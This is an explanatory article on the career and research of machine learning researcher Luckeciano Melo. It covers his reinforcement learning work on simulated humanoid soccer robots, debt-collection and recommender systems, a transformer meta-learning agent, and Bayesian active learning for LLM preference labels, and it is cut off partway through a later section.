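# Luckeciano C. Melo: career and research, from robot soccer in Brazil to language models at Oxford

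## Education and robot soccer research at ITA, 2014 to 2019

Luckeciano Carvalho Melo is a Brazilian machine learning researcher. Since 2023 he has been a DPhil student at the University of Oxford, where Yarin Gal and Alessandro Abate supervise him. He trained at the Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA) in São José dos Campos, where he taught simulated humanoid robots to run and kick. He then worked at Microsoft and, alongside that job, led a reinforcement learning group at Deep Learning Brazil. In 2022 he published a paper on transformers that adapt to new tasks. On his profile page at OATML, his Oxford research group, he says he aims to design agents that learn from interaction "in an efficient, generalist, safe, and adaptive way". His Oxford papers deal mostly with language models.

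Reinforcement learning (RL), which recurs throughout Melo's work, trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training aims to maximize the total reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and in this work it is a neural network. For a language model, the next action is the next token.

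Policy gradient methods run the current policy, estimate which actions worked better than expected, and adjust the network's parameters to make those actions more likely. The estimates are noisy, and a single update that is too large can ruin a policy that took hours to train. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how much each update changes the policy.

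Two more terms, both from Bayesian statistics, matter for the Oxford papers. A posterior is the probability distribution over a model's parameters after accounting for the data. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of data. For example, someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin only twice has epistemic uncertainty about its bias. A thousand more tosses would show the bias, but the next toss would still be unpredictable.

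### Degrees, theses and the ITAndroids team

According to his CV (Melo, 2023), Melo studied for a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from 2014 to 2018 and a master's from 2017 to 2019. His bachelor's thesis was *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Humanoid Kick Motion*, and its code is on his GitHub account, luckeciano. His master's thesis was *Imitation Learning and Meta-Learning for Optimizing Humanoid Robot Motions*. *Learning Humanoid Robot Running Skills through Proximal Policy Optimization* (Melo and Máximo, 2019) credits both theses to Melo, Marcos Maximo and Adilson Marques da Cunha, which suggests that the latter two, both ITA researchers, supervised him. Maximo, a professor at ITA, co-wrote all the motion papers with him.

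Melo's bachelor's thesis won ITA's award for the best computer engineering thesis of 2018. In October 2019, he announced three more awards on his personal site: best Brazilian master's dissertation in AI, best master's dissertation in a national robotics contest, and best paper at the Latin American Robotics Symposium for the work on running.

The robots belonged to ITAndroids, the student robotics team that Maximo leads. *ITAndroids Soccer3D Team Description Paper 2019* (Melo, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of about 40 engineering students whose 3D simulation squad began in 2012 with Java code from the German team Magma Offenburg and moved to C++ in 2015. Melo joined that year and, by his own account, helped write the new code base. The squad plays in RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, in a league where each side fields 11 simulated Nao robots. A Nao is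 about 57 cm tall, weighs 4.5 kg and has 22 joints.

Melo's CV is the only source for the team's placings. It lists sixth, ninth and seventh place in the RoboCup league in 2016, 2017 and 2019, fourth place in the league's scientific challenge in Sydney in 2019, and second place in the Latin American competition every year from 2015 to 2018. These results suggest a team that was strong in its region but middling in the world. Melo's research was on the robots' basic motions, which matter a great deal in this league because a clever strategy is little use to a robot that walks slowly and kicks badly.

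### Learning to run

Earlier in 2019, Miguel Abreu, Luis Paulo Reis and Nuno Lau had used PPO to train a simulated Nao to run faster than any before it. Melo and Máximo used the same algorithm, joint control method and sprinting task, but gave the network more inputs.

The network receives 89 numbers fifty times a second. They include the angles of 20 joints (excluding the two neck joints), the height and heading of the torso, the position of the centre of mass, gyroscope and accelerometer readings, and the forces under each foot. Three counters track the time since the run began and since each foot last touched the ground. Another 43 numbers give the rate of change of the other readings, since a single snapshot of a tilting robot does not show which way it is moving.

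The output is one number between −1 and 1 for each of the 20 joints. The software scales that number to the joint's range to get a target angle. It then commands an angular speed equal to seven times the difference between the target and current angles, up to the joint's speed limit. A joint 0.1 radians short of its target would turn at 0.7 radians per second.

At each time step, the reward was the distance the robot had moved forward since the last one, with no terms for legs, balance or style. A fall ended the episode, so a robot that toppled early lost the reward for any distance it could still have covered. Melo and Máximo used two versions of the task. In one, the episode also ended at a finish line 28 metres from the start, so a robot that could already cross the field gained little by going faster. The other version therefore fixed the length at 400 time steps, or eight seconds, so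 that extra speed always meant extra distance.

Training repeats one cycle. Nineteen machines run the current policy in parallel and gather 4,096 time steps each. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each state. Comparing that prediction with what actually followed gives the advantage A of the action, which is positive if the action did better than expected. PPO then takes the ratio r between the probability of that action under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

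min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where ε was 0.1. Take an action with a positive advantage. Making it more likely raises the objective until it is 10% more likely than before. Beyond that point the clip cancels any further gain, and nothing pushes the update onward. For an action with a negative advantage, the same thing happens once it is 10% less likely. After ten passes over the data, the machines collect a fresh batch with the new policy.

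Each version of the task ran for 200 million time steps, or about 46 days of robot time, which the cluster completed in roughly 20 hours. The robot could cross the whole field after about four hours, and it had matched the earlier record after about 72 million steps.

The finished policy reached a top speed of 3.91 metres per second in tests over 1,000 runs, or almost seven times the robot's height every second. Melo and Máximo put this at about 50.3% above the previous best. But the longer journal version, *Learning Humanoid Robot Running Motions with Symmetry Incentive through Proximal Policy Optimization* (Melo, Melo and Maximo, 2021), gives the old record as 2.5 metres per second, which would make the gain 56%. The robot also ran fairly straight, ending on average 1.5 degrees off its line.

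In the journal version, Melo and colleagues attribute the increase in speed mostly to the richer observations, above all the centre of mass, which helps the robot keep its balance while it explores. This is plausible, but the new method also differed from the old one in PPO's settings and in how it collected data, and the comparison with the record cannot separate these causes. They also found that PPO was very sensitive to its settings, and they had tried only a few combinations.

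All of this work was done in simulation. Neither paper tests the policy on a physical Nao, so the speed is not direct evidence of what a real robot could do with real motors and an uneven floor. Every input is either a raw sensor reading or a quantity that a robot could estimate from its sensors, which would help with transferring the policy to a real robot, but the transfer would still need to be tested. The team had also not added the sprint to its soccer play by 2021, since the robot still needed motions for starting and stopping.

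### A more natural gait

The fastest policy ran oddly, with the right leg always in front of the left, as in a gallop, and the torso leaning. The reward depended only on distance, so any gait that covered ground was acceptable. In the conference paper, Melo and Máximo had already tried one remedy, which was to raise the torso height below which an episode ended from 27 cm to 33 cm. The robot then ran more upright, at 3.81 metres per second, but fell more often.

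Melo shared lead authorship of the journal version with Dicksiano Melo, also of ITA, and the two tried to correct the asymmetry directly. They changed the training data rather than the reward, although the title refers to a "symmetry incentive". For every step the robot took, they added a mirrored copy with the left and right joints swapped, the signs of sideways and twisting movements reversed, and the reward unchanged. A network trained on both copies should learn to treat the robot's two sides alike.

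At first this failed. With mirrored data throughout training, the robot took some steps and fell. Melo and colleagues suspect that mirroring conflicts with PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. If the policy gallops with the right leg in front, the mirrored data show a gallop with the left leg in front, which that policy would almost never produce.

So they split the training in two and tried both orders. Ordinary training followed by mirrored data failed again. Starting with only 45,000 time steps of mirrored data and then switching to ordinary training produced a robot that crossed the field with its legs alternating. Apparently that short first phase was enough to steer the policy away from the gallop. From videos and still frames, they judged the new gait more natural, but its top speed was lower, so it was not clearly better for a team that wants to win matches.

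### Kicking by imitation

The group at first had little success starting its running policies from a copy of the team's own walk, and got better results training them from scratch. For kicking, however, imitation proved essential, because RL alone converged early on poor kicks.

The copying method dates from 2018. Soccer teams often program a kick as keyframes, a sequence of timed poses. Melo, Maximo and da Cunha (2019), in *Learning Humanoid Robot Motions Through Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to reproduce such a motion. The network takes only the time since the motion began as input, and outputs the angles of the 22 joints and a signal that marks the end. Because training requires only recorded joint angles, the researchers could also copy rival teams' motions through a modified game server, without seeing the rivals' code.

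The copied kick looked identical to the original, with an average error of 0.018 radians per joint, but it performed worse. It succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the original, and sent the ball an average of 7.16 metres instead of 8.92. A walk copied from UT Austin Villa, then the league's champion, reached 0.23 metres per second, compared with 0.87 for the original. The networks replay a motion without feedback from the body, so they don't correct small errors. But Melo and his co-authors wanted the copies mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

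The 2019 team report gives the results of that second step. In a separate test, the imitated kick travelled 4.82 metres. After PPO training, the best version reached 8.26 metres, close to the original hand-made kick's 9.05, and sent the ball higher. The team also tested a Nao with toes, whose larger foot mostly hit the ground when it used the original keyframes. Melo and colleagues report that after imitation and PPO training, this robot kicked successfully 95% of the time, with an average distance of 9.47 metres.

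### Bottom-Up Meta-Policy Search

Melo, Maximo and da Cunha (2019) apply meta-reinforcement learning to soccer passes in *Bottom-Up Meta-Policy Search*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Here each task is to pass the ball a target distance between 7 and 18 metres, since training a separate policy for every distance is wasteful.

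The method, BUMPS for short, first uses imitation and then PPO to train an expert policy for each of 23 kick distances, spaced half a metre apart. The researchers record one kick from each expert and label it with its distance. They then train a single network, the meta-policy, to reproduce all the recorded kicks, with the distance as an extra input. This stage is supervised learning, which is much more stable than RL and needs no further time in the simulator.

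The network is meant to fill the gaps, so if it can kick 10 metres and 10.5 metres, a request for 10.2 should produce a movement between the two. The ball may not travel exactly the distance requested, though, so BUMPS adds a second stage, Policy Filtering. To kick 10.2 metres, it tries a range of nearby requests in the simulator, measures where the ball ends up, and keeps whichever came closest. The best policy for 10.2 metres may be the one the network gives for 10.4.

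Melo and colleagues tested distances a tenth of a metre apart. The average misses were as follows.

| Policy | Tested on | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate experts | their own distances | 0.57 m |
| Meta-policy, 4 hidden layers | test distances | 0.72 m |
| Meta-policy, 11 hidden layers | test distances | 0.68 m |
| 4 layers, with filtering | test distances | 0.45 m |
| 11 layers, with filtering | test distances | 0.43 m |
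| Both networks, with filtering | test distances | 0.40 m |
| 4 layers, filtering about ten times as many requests | test distances | 0.40 m |

The filtered policies beat the experts that the network had learned from, which is a good result for so simple a method, though it should be discounted somewhat. The two unfiltered averages leave out the roughly one-tenth of distances at which the meta-policy kicked successfully less than 70% of the time. The test distances listed in the paper overlap with the training distances. Picking the best of many noisy trials also means picking some that were merely lucky, so part of the improvement from filtering may come from the selection itself.

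For comparison, they trained one network directly with PPO, starting from a copied 12-metre kick and giving it a random target distance in every episode. In six runs, the reward collapsed. BUMPS therefore worked where one plain form of multi-task RL did not. However, they had carried over most of PPO's settings from the single-distance experts, and in Melo's experience with running, such settings mattered a great deal.

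It is not yet known how well the idea works beyond kicking. A single number describes each kicking task, and nearby numbers require similar movements, which makes this about the easiest case for interpolating between tasks. Tasks that differ in kind, such as kicking and getting up, have no such natural order, and the authors suggested that a network might learn a suitable description of them. They did not compare BUMPS with other meta-reinforcement learning methods, and they left standard benchmarks for future work. As in the running research, the experiments used no physical robot.

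## Applied reinforcement learning, Microsoft and a transformer that adapts to new tasks, 2019 to 2023

From 2019 to 2023, Melo was head of reinforcement learning research at Deep Learning Brazil, also called the Center of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence. He worked there remotely and part-time, and from 2020 he also worked at Microsoft.

According to Melo's CV, he joined Microsoft in Vancouver as a software engineer and worked until 2021 on services that move data from SQL databases into the company's cloud storage. He then worked in Seattle until 2023 as an applied scientist on the Bing search engine, where he was technical lead of a project to extract meaning from web pages. He says he led the development of the project's first deep learning model that worked from a page's HTML and scaled to 400 billion documents. He also built a pipeline that used a large language model to label training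 examples. He says this cut labelling costs considerably and improved model quality by 20%, but he does not say how quality was measured. None of the publications on his CV covers the Bing work.

At Deep Learning Brazil, Melo ran projects with industry partners. One built recommender systems for a food delivery company. Another, PulseRL, had three student researchers and chose which debtors to contact. A third, Recovery, had ten student researchers and used reinforcement learning in debt negotiation. Melo says it improved performance on half of the user traffic.

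### Learning from logged data

A company cannot let an untrained agent experiment on its customers as freely as it could in a robot simulator, so Melo's applied papers mostly start from logs of what an older system did. These logs show, for example, how a user responded to the hotel on the screen, but not how the same user would have responded to another one. A hotel that the old system rarely showed will have few clicks, however good it is. These gaps make it hard both to train a new policy and to evaluate one.

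Santana, Brandão and colleagues (2020) built *MARS-Gym*, an open-source toolkit for this problem in online marketplaces. Melo was one of four equal lead authors, and iFood Research, part of a Brazilian food delivery company, funded the work. MARS-Gym turns a marketplace's log into a simulator. It keeps only successful interactions, such as a click through to a booking site, and replays them in order. At each step the agent takes a user and some context as input, recommends one item, and receives a reward if that item matches the one in the log. The agents are contextual bandits, a simple kind of RL agent that optimizes only the immediate reward of each choice.

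The users and their choices in the simulation are real, but the simulator is harsh because it accepts only one answer for each user. Someone who clicked on one hotel might have been just as happy with another, but the simulator gives no reward for the other one.

MARS-Gym therefore adds estimators that correct for the old system's habits. One of them, inverse propensity scoring, takes the average over the log of

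(π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)) · r

where x is the user and context, a is the recommendation in the log, r is its reward, and each π is the probability that a policy makes that recommendation. If the old system showed a hotel 10% of the time and the new one would show it 40% of the time, each success with that hotel counts four times. The drawback is that a hotel the old system almost never showed gets an enormous weight, so a handful of clicks can swing the result. Santana and colleagues rely mainly on a "doubly robust" estimator, which starts from a model's predictions of the reward and uses the weights only to correct its errors. It is accurate if either the reward model or the estimate of the old policy is accurate.

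They tested the toolkit on hotel searches from Trivago. For Chicago, the best bandit reached a precision of 0.338, compared with 0.074 for always recommending the most popular hotel. Two policies that learned directly from the right answers, without the simulator, did slightly better, at 0.354 and 0.344. Their task was easier, because a bandit finds out the right answer only when it guesses it. The policy trained with propensity weights had the lower precision of the two but the higher doubly robust score, 0.320 against 0.312, which is a desirable trade-off but a small one.

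The toolkit also compares how well a recommender serves different groups, which can reveal gaps that an average score would hide. Across 12 cities, one bandit was worse at finding the right accommodation when the property had accessibility features, and much better with hotels than with hostels or apartments. Santana and colleagues blame biases in the data and suggest rebalancing it.

The same team also worked on choosing between whole recommenders. *Contextual Meta-Bandit for Recommender Systems Selection* (Santana, Melo and colleagues, 2020) describes a meta-bandit that uses the context of each interaction to pick one of several recommenders, which then picks the item. From the rewards, the meta-bandit gradually learns which recommender suits which situation. In one version, it usually picks the recommender with the highest predicted reward and occasionally tries one at random. Unlike the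 other projects, this one experiments on live users, but only with recommenders the company already has.

### PulseRL and debt collection

Bandits ignore long-term effects, which matter in debt collection because a message today may lead to a repayment deal weeks later. In *PulseRL*, Melo, Martins and colleagues (2021) therefore used full RL for Acordo Certo, a Brazilian platform where people negotiate their debts. Each day the agent chooses which users to notify by text message or email. It receives a reward when a user signs up or agrees to a repayment deal, based on that customer's predicted lifetime value, and a small penalty for every message.

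PulseRL uses Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects after taking it. Standard Q-learning moves each Q-value towards the immediate reward plus the highest Q-value in the next state. For actions that rarely appear in the log, the network's estimates are little more than guesses, and taking the highest one favours guesses that are too high. An agent learning from a fixed log can't discover these mistakes by trying the overrated actions with users, so the errors spread to the values of earlier states. AIhub's *Offline reinforcement learning* (2021), by the developers of CQL, describes the same difficulty.

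CQL adds a penalty to the training loss:

α · ( log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s is the state, a is the action in the log, the sum runs over every action a′, and α sets the penalty's strength. Minimising the first term lowers all the values, the highest ones most, while the second term raises the logged action's value. Suppose "notify" and "don't notify" have equal values for a user, and the logged action is "don't notify". The penalty then raises the value of "don't notify" and lowers the value of "notify" by the same amount. If similar users in the log received messages half of the time, these changes would cancel out. The value of an action missing from the data is only lowered, so the agent avoids that action unless it has evidence from similar cases.

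Melo and colleagues tested the system on real users, about 8,000 per model at first and later 20,000 for the CQL models. They compared it with a policy that imitated the old system and with two standard RL algorithms, PPO and DQN, which both started from imitation. The PulseRL version that stayed fixed after deployment beat all three on signups and repayment agreements throughout the test. A version that retrained every day finished with the best signup rate but was no better than the baselines on agreements. In a separate test on the logs, DQN's highest Q-values reached more than 1,000 times those of PulseRL, the kind of inflation that CQL is meant to prevent.

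However, both success rates are successes divided by messages sent, and PulseRL sent fewer messages than the imitation policy. A model that contacts only the users most likely to agree can have a higher rate but produce fewer agreements in total. The rates show that PulseRL's messages were well targeted, which saves money, but not that it recovered more debt.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning* found that conservative Q-learning performed about as well as a rule-based strategy, while standard Q-learning generally did worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025), which PulseRL co-author Bryan Oliveira posted on his site, reports that RL policies for setting discounts collected more than established baselines at a large financial institution.

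### A transformer that works out its task

Melo returned to meta-reinforcement learning in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), which he wrote alone and presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. His agent, TrMRL, has to infer the task from experience, whereas the network in his earlier Bottom-Up Meta-Policy Search received the target distance of each kick as an input.

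In one benchmark, for example, a simulated "half cheetah" must run at a target speed that the agent cannot see. The reward depends on the gap between the current speed and the target. If the cheetah is running at speed 1 and the reward corresponds to a gap of 0.5, the target could be 0.5 or 1.5. The agent can tell which is right after a second step at a different speed, provided that it remembers the first.

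RL², a 2016 method, gave agents this kind of memory using a recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single hidden state. Training on many tasks sets the network's weights. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. TrMRL keeps this scheme but replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which can access each stored step directly.

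At every time step, TrMRL turns the state, action, reward and a flag for the end of the episode into a vector, which Melo calls a working memory. It keeps a fixed number of the most recent ones. The transformer's attention mechanism compares the current memory with each stored one and converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to one. It then computes

μ_t = Σ α_{t,n} · v_n

where v_n is a linear transformation of the memory from step n, and α_{t,n} is its weight at the current step t. Melo treats this weighted average as a representation of the task. The weights depend on what has just happened, so the same network behaves differently in different tasks without any retraining. Each further layer repeats the process on the output of the layer before, and a policy network turns the final result into an action.

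For training, Melo ran two episodes per task, joined them into one long trajectory, and used PPO to maximise the total reward. An agent could therefore get more reward by identifying the task early.

### The theorem

Melo supports the design with a theorem that the output of attention has a Bayes risk no higher than that of any single memory in the set. Bayes risk here means the expected loss from choosing one representation when the right one is uncertain. The loss is negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point the same way. The output is in this sense a consensus, on average at least as close to the memories as any one of them is.

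The result assumes that the memories have unit length and that the attention weights approximate the posterior distribution over memories. It depends heavily on the second assumption, which Melo does not derive. A consensus among the memories can also be wrong about the task.

The proof also has a gap. It measures similarity with a dot product, which equals cosine similarity only for vectors of unit length, and an average of unit vectors is usually shorter than that. For example, if two perpendicular memories have weights 0.9 and 0.1, their weighted average scores 0.82 while the first memory alone scores 0.9, so the inequality fails. Rescaling the average to unit length raises its score to about 0.91, and the theorem then holds if the transformed memories also have unit length.

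Melo also checked the idea on a policy trained to control a half cheetah. From layer to layer, the representations moved closer to the final one and predicted the policy's actions better. But the policy acts on the final layer's output, so later layers would probably predict its actions better even if they didn't compute a consensus.

### Keeping the training stable

Transformers are often unstable early in training. The usual remedy is to start with a very low learning rate and raise it slowly, but RL algorithms are sensitive to the learning rate. They also recover less easily from a bad start, because the policy collects its own training data. For example, if a simulated cheetah falls over after a few bad updates, it keeps exploring from the ground and learns little about running.

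Melo solved this with T-Fixup, Huang and colleagues' 2020 method for setting a network's initial weights. It multiplies certain weight matrices by 0.67 · L^(−1/4), where L is the number of layers, so deeper networks start with smaller weights. This keeps the first updates small enough that training doesn't need the slow start. TrMRL trained stably without the changes to the transformer's architecture or the restrictions on its inputs that earlier researchers had used.

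T-Fixup was crucial on the half cheetah task but made no difference when a robot arm had to reach for a point, a task where even random movements earn an informative reward. This supports Melo's explanation that the danger is poor early exploration.

### Results and where the method lost

The locomotion benchmarks were the half cheetah and a simulated ant that had to go forwards or backwards. The manipulation benchmarks came from Meta-World, a set of robot arm tasks, and included reaching for a point and pushing an object. Melo compared TrMRL with four methods:

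- RL², with its recurrent memory.
- MAML, which looks for initial weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task.
- PEARL, which infers a description of the task and can reuse old training data.
- VariBAD, which adds an explicit estimate of the agent's uncertainty about the task to a recurrent memory.

Melo reports most results as curves averaged over three runs. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) give approximate values from his plots for the half cheetah. Rewards closer to zero are better.

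| Method | Target speeds from 0 to 3, as in training | Target speeds from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| TrMRL | −25 | −100 |
| RL² | −25 | −150 |
| VariBAD | −25 | −100 to −300 |
| MAML | −150 | −400 to −500 |

TrMRL's clearest advantage was on speeds outside the training range, but that test covers only one environment and one number, and the new speeds are right next to the old ones. TrMRL also adapted fast, reaching its best performance on the half cheetah after about 20 time steps, whereas PEARL and MAML needed a few episodes.

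VariBAD did better on the pushing task. Hoppmann and Scholz read its success rate as between 0.5 and 0.8, against a steady 0.5 for TrMRL. Melo's explanation is that the early steps of this task fit many possible goals, so tracking uncertainty explicitly helps. He suggested adding VariBAD's training objective to TrMRL. PEARL learned the locomotion tasks from less data, but it failed at manipulation and performed poorly at the faster target speeds.

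TrMRL had the best learning performance on the most varied benchmark, a set of 45 manipulation tasks. Melo took the result as evidence of better generalisation across very different tasks. But on this benchmark he tested the agents on the tasks they had trained on, so the result is better evidence that one network could learn all 45.

The best memory length also varied by task. Five steps were enough for the half-cheetah task, and longer memories slowed learning. In the reaching task, where a single reward is consistent with a target at any point on a sphere around the gripper, learning kept improving as the memory grew to 50 steps.

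### Later reception

Other researchers soon compared their methods with TrMRL. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) calls it the closest baseline to its own method and runs it with a memory of five steps. Given Melo's results on reaching tasks, that setting could understate TrMRL's performance on tasks that need a longer memory. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) credits Melo with showing that transformers can match and sometimes exceed earlier meta-reinforcement learning methods.

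DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented the most ambitious agent of this kind in January 2023, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained a transformer called the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in a 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. AdA adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

In their survey, first posted in February 2026, Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line from MAML through RL², VariBAD and TrMRL to AdA. They credit TrMRL with bringing transformers into this line, but note that it needed a hand-designed architecture for each type of observation, whereas AdA confines the observation-specific part to a separate encoder. They describe AdA as a transformer-based version of VariBAD, a combination Melo had proposed. DeepMind's own account places AdA closer to RL². The team cites Melo and the original RL² papers for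 its use of transformers in fast adaptation, but it used a different RL algorithm and stabilised training by changing the architecture, without T-Fixup.

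## Choosing which human preferences to label: the 2024 paper with Tigas, Abate and Gal

In October 2023 Melo moved to Oxford to begin a DPhil, Oxford's term for a PhD, and joined two research groups in the computer science department. Yarin Gal leads OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, and works on Bayesian deep learning, which aims to make neural networks estimate how uncertain they are. Alessandro Abate leads OXCAV, the Oxford Control and Verification group, and works on proving that automated systems, including ones that learn, behave safely. Melo's papers with them acknowledge a US Air Force research grant.

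*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduces BAL-PM, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling, a method that chooses which pairs of answers people should compare. Panagiotis Tigas had already worked with Gal on Causal-BALD, a 2021 method that chooses which outcomes to observe when estimating a treatment's effect. BAL-PM builds on the same measure of uncertainty. Melo later co-wrote a paper that uses uncertainty estimates to check the steps of mathematical reasoning.

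### The cost of preference labels

Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human preferences. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the preference model rates highly. These ratings serve as the reward, as distance covered did for Melo's running robots.

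In their conference slides, Melo and colleagues say that 100,000 preference labels can cost anywhere from hundreds to millions of dollars, and that large collections take months. Labels cost more in fields that need experts, such as medicine. They are also noisy, since labellers agree with one another only about 60–75% of the time.

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people label, with the aim of learning more from each one. This had worked well on images, including in Gal's own research. In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving made an early attempt to apply it to language preferences. They trained an ensemble of preference models and asked for labels where the models disagreed most, but found no gain over choosing pairs at random. They suspected that their models were too similar, because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

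Melo and his co-authors offer a different explanation, that the pairs with the most disagreement tend to resemble one another, so labelling many of them wastes effort. Both explanations can be true, but BAL-PM addresses only the similarity between pairs. The members of its ensemble also share a single language model.

### Measuring disagreement

BAL-PM's preference model follows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The network gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

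p = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Because the network scores single answers, many researchers call it a reward model.

A single network gives one probability, so a prediction of 50% cannot show whether two answers are equally good or the network was trained on nothing similar. BAL-PM therefore trains several small networks, called adapters, that take their input from the same large language model. The language model's own weights stay frozen, so the most demanding part of the computation needs to run only once for each text. The adapters act as a rough sample from the posterior, and their predictions tend to differ more when the labels provide less evidence about which answer is preferred.

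The disagreement score is called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement:

U = H( average of the pₖ ) − average of the H(pₖ)

pₖ is the prediction of adapter k, and H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero when the outcome is certain. The first term measures the ensemble's total uncertainty about the label, and the second measures how much would remain if we knew which adapter was right. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty, which a label can reduce.

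Suppose two adapters predict 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit. Each adapter alone is fairly confident, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the pair's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If both adapters predict 0.5, the average is still 0.5, but each adapter's own entropy is also one bit, so the score is zero. Both adapters predict that people will split evenly on this pair, so the model would learn almost nothing from another label. Because these labels are so noisy, a method that only looked for predictions near 50% could use much of its labeling budget on such pairs.

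### Why disagreement alone picks near-duplicates

Retraining after every label would be impractical at this scale, so a method has to choose a whole batch at once. BALD scores each pair without considering the others in the batch. If the pool holds ten close variants of a post on which the ensemble's models disagree, all ten score highly, and simply taking the highest-scoring pairs would send them all to the labellers.

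In the example above, two copies of the pair that split the adapters 0.9 to 0.1 have scores that add up to 1.06 bits. Labels from two independent people would give only about 0.74 bits together, since the second mostly repeats the first. Ten copies would have a combined score of 5.3 bits, but with only two adapters, their labels can't give more than the one bit needed to identify the right adapter.

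BatchBALD, which Gal and two colleagues published in 2019, corrects this by computing the information in the batch as a whole. But the number of possible sets of labels doubles with each added pair, so ten pairs have 1,024 and a hundred have more than 10^30. Approximations reduce the computation, but Melo and his co-authors judged that even these required too much for this task.

### Adding a reward for new prompts

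BAL-PM keeps the simple score and adds a second term:

score = U(x, y₁, y₂) + β · E(x)

The term E(x) estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy, or spread, of the prompts chosen so far, and β sets its weight. The language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which places it at a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. BAL-PM then applies a nearest-neighbour estimator of entropy from physics. Leaving out constants, it gives

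E(x) = log D(x) − ψ( n(x) + 1 ) / d

D(x) is the distance from the prompt to one of its near neighbours among all the available prompts, so it is large where prompts are sparse. The count n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts within that distance, d is the number of dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt therefore scores well if it lies in a sparse region or if the method has not yet chosen any prompts near it.

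This term needs no labels, so BAL-PM can update it in the middle of a batch. It picks the pair with the highest total, adds one to the count of every prompt that has the new pick within its radius, then picks again. The first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's E(x) by 1/d, the second by half as much and the third by a third as much. Among the ten similar posts, the first pick lowers the totals of the other nine, so a different kind of post can overtake them. The disagreement scores stay fixed until the labels arrive and BAL-PM retrains the adapters.

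The entropy term depends only on the prompts. Two very different pairs of answers to the same prompt are therefore the same point in the space, even though people might learn different things from them. The disagreement term has to account for the differences between the answers.

### What the experiments found

Melo and his co-authors simulated labelling with Reddit TL;DR, a set of 92,858 comparisons in which people had already chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post. They revealed the human choice for a pair only after a method had selected that pair. They tested the preference models on other Reddit posts and on 2,284 pairs of summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The second test was out of distribution, because the models had trained only on Reddit. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

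They measured log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice a person made. It rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses. A model that gives 90% to the right answer scores −0.11, one that gives 50% to each answer scores −0.69, and one that gives 90% to the wrong answer scores −2.30.

BAL-PM matched random choice with 33% fewer labels on Reddit and 68% fewer on the news summaries. The larger reduction on news makes sense if varied prompts help a model cope with unfamiliar text. But the news test set is small, and when the learning curve is flat, a slightly better model can match one trained on far more data, which can make the reduction in labels look large.

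With much larger base models, of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31–33% fewer labels than random selection.

BAL-PM also beat stochastic policies, an existing way to reduce duplicates with little extra compute. These policies, another line of work from Gal's group, add random noise to the BALD scores before ranking the pairs. The noise spreads the batch over more of the pool, but it doesn't depend on which pairs are alike, so two near-copies can still both be selected. BAL-PM's advantage over these policies is good evidence that using the prompts themselves to choose pairs helps.

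Reddit TL;DR probably suits the method, though. Its posts often appear several times with different summaries, so the method has a lot of repetition to avoid. It would gain less on a pool with one pair per prompt.

### How far the savings reach

In their slides, Melo and colleagues claim savings of hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work at the current scale of language models. The dollar savings are that large only near the top of their own price range. Cutting 100,000 labels by a third saves about $330,000 if the full set costs a million dollars, but very little if it costs a few hundred dollars.

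They acknowledge as a limitation that BAL-PM relies heavily on the language model's representation of the prompts. A nonsense prompt may lie far from every sensible one and so score as novel, but a label for it would be useless. Reddit TL;DR is a curated research dataset. Prompts collected from the public contain more junk, so the method would probably need a filter there.

A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't test whether training a language model against BAL-PM's preference models improves its answers. A preference model that predicts human choices better should be a better guide, but reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever the preference model overrates, and an average score over existing summaries is weak evidence about those cases.

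### Later evidence on preference models

Several groups have since studied which pairs to label. None of the studies below tested BAL-PM, so their results are more relevant to the idea behind it than to the method itself.

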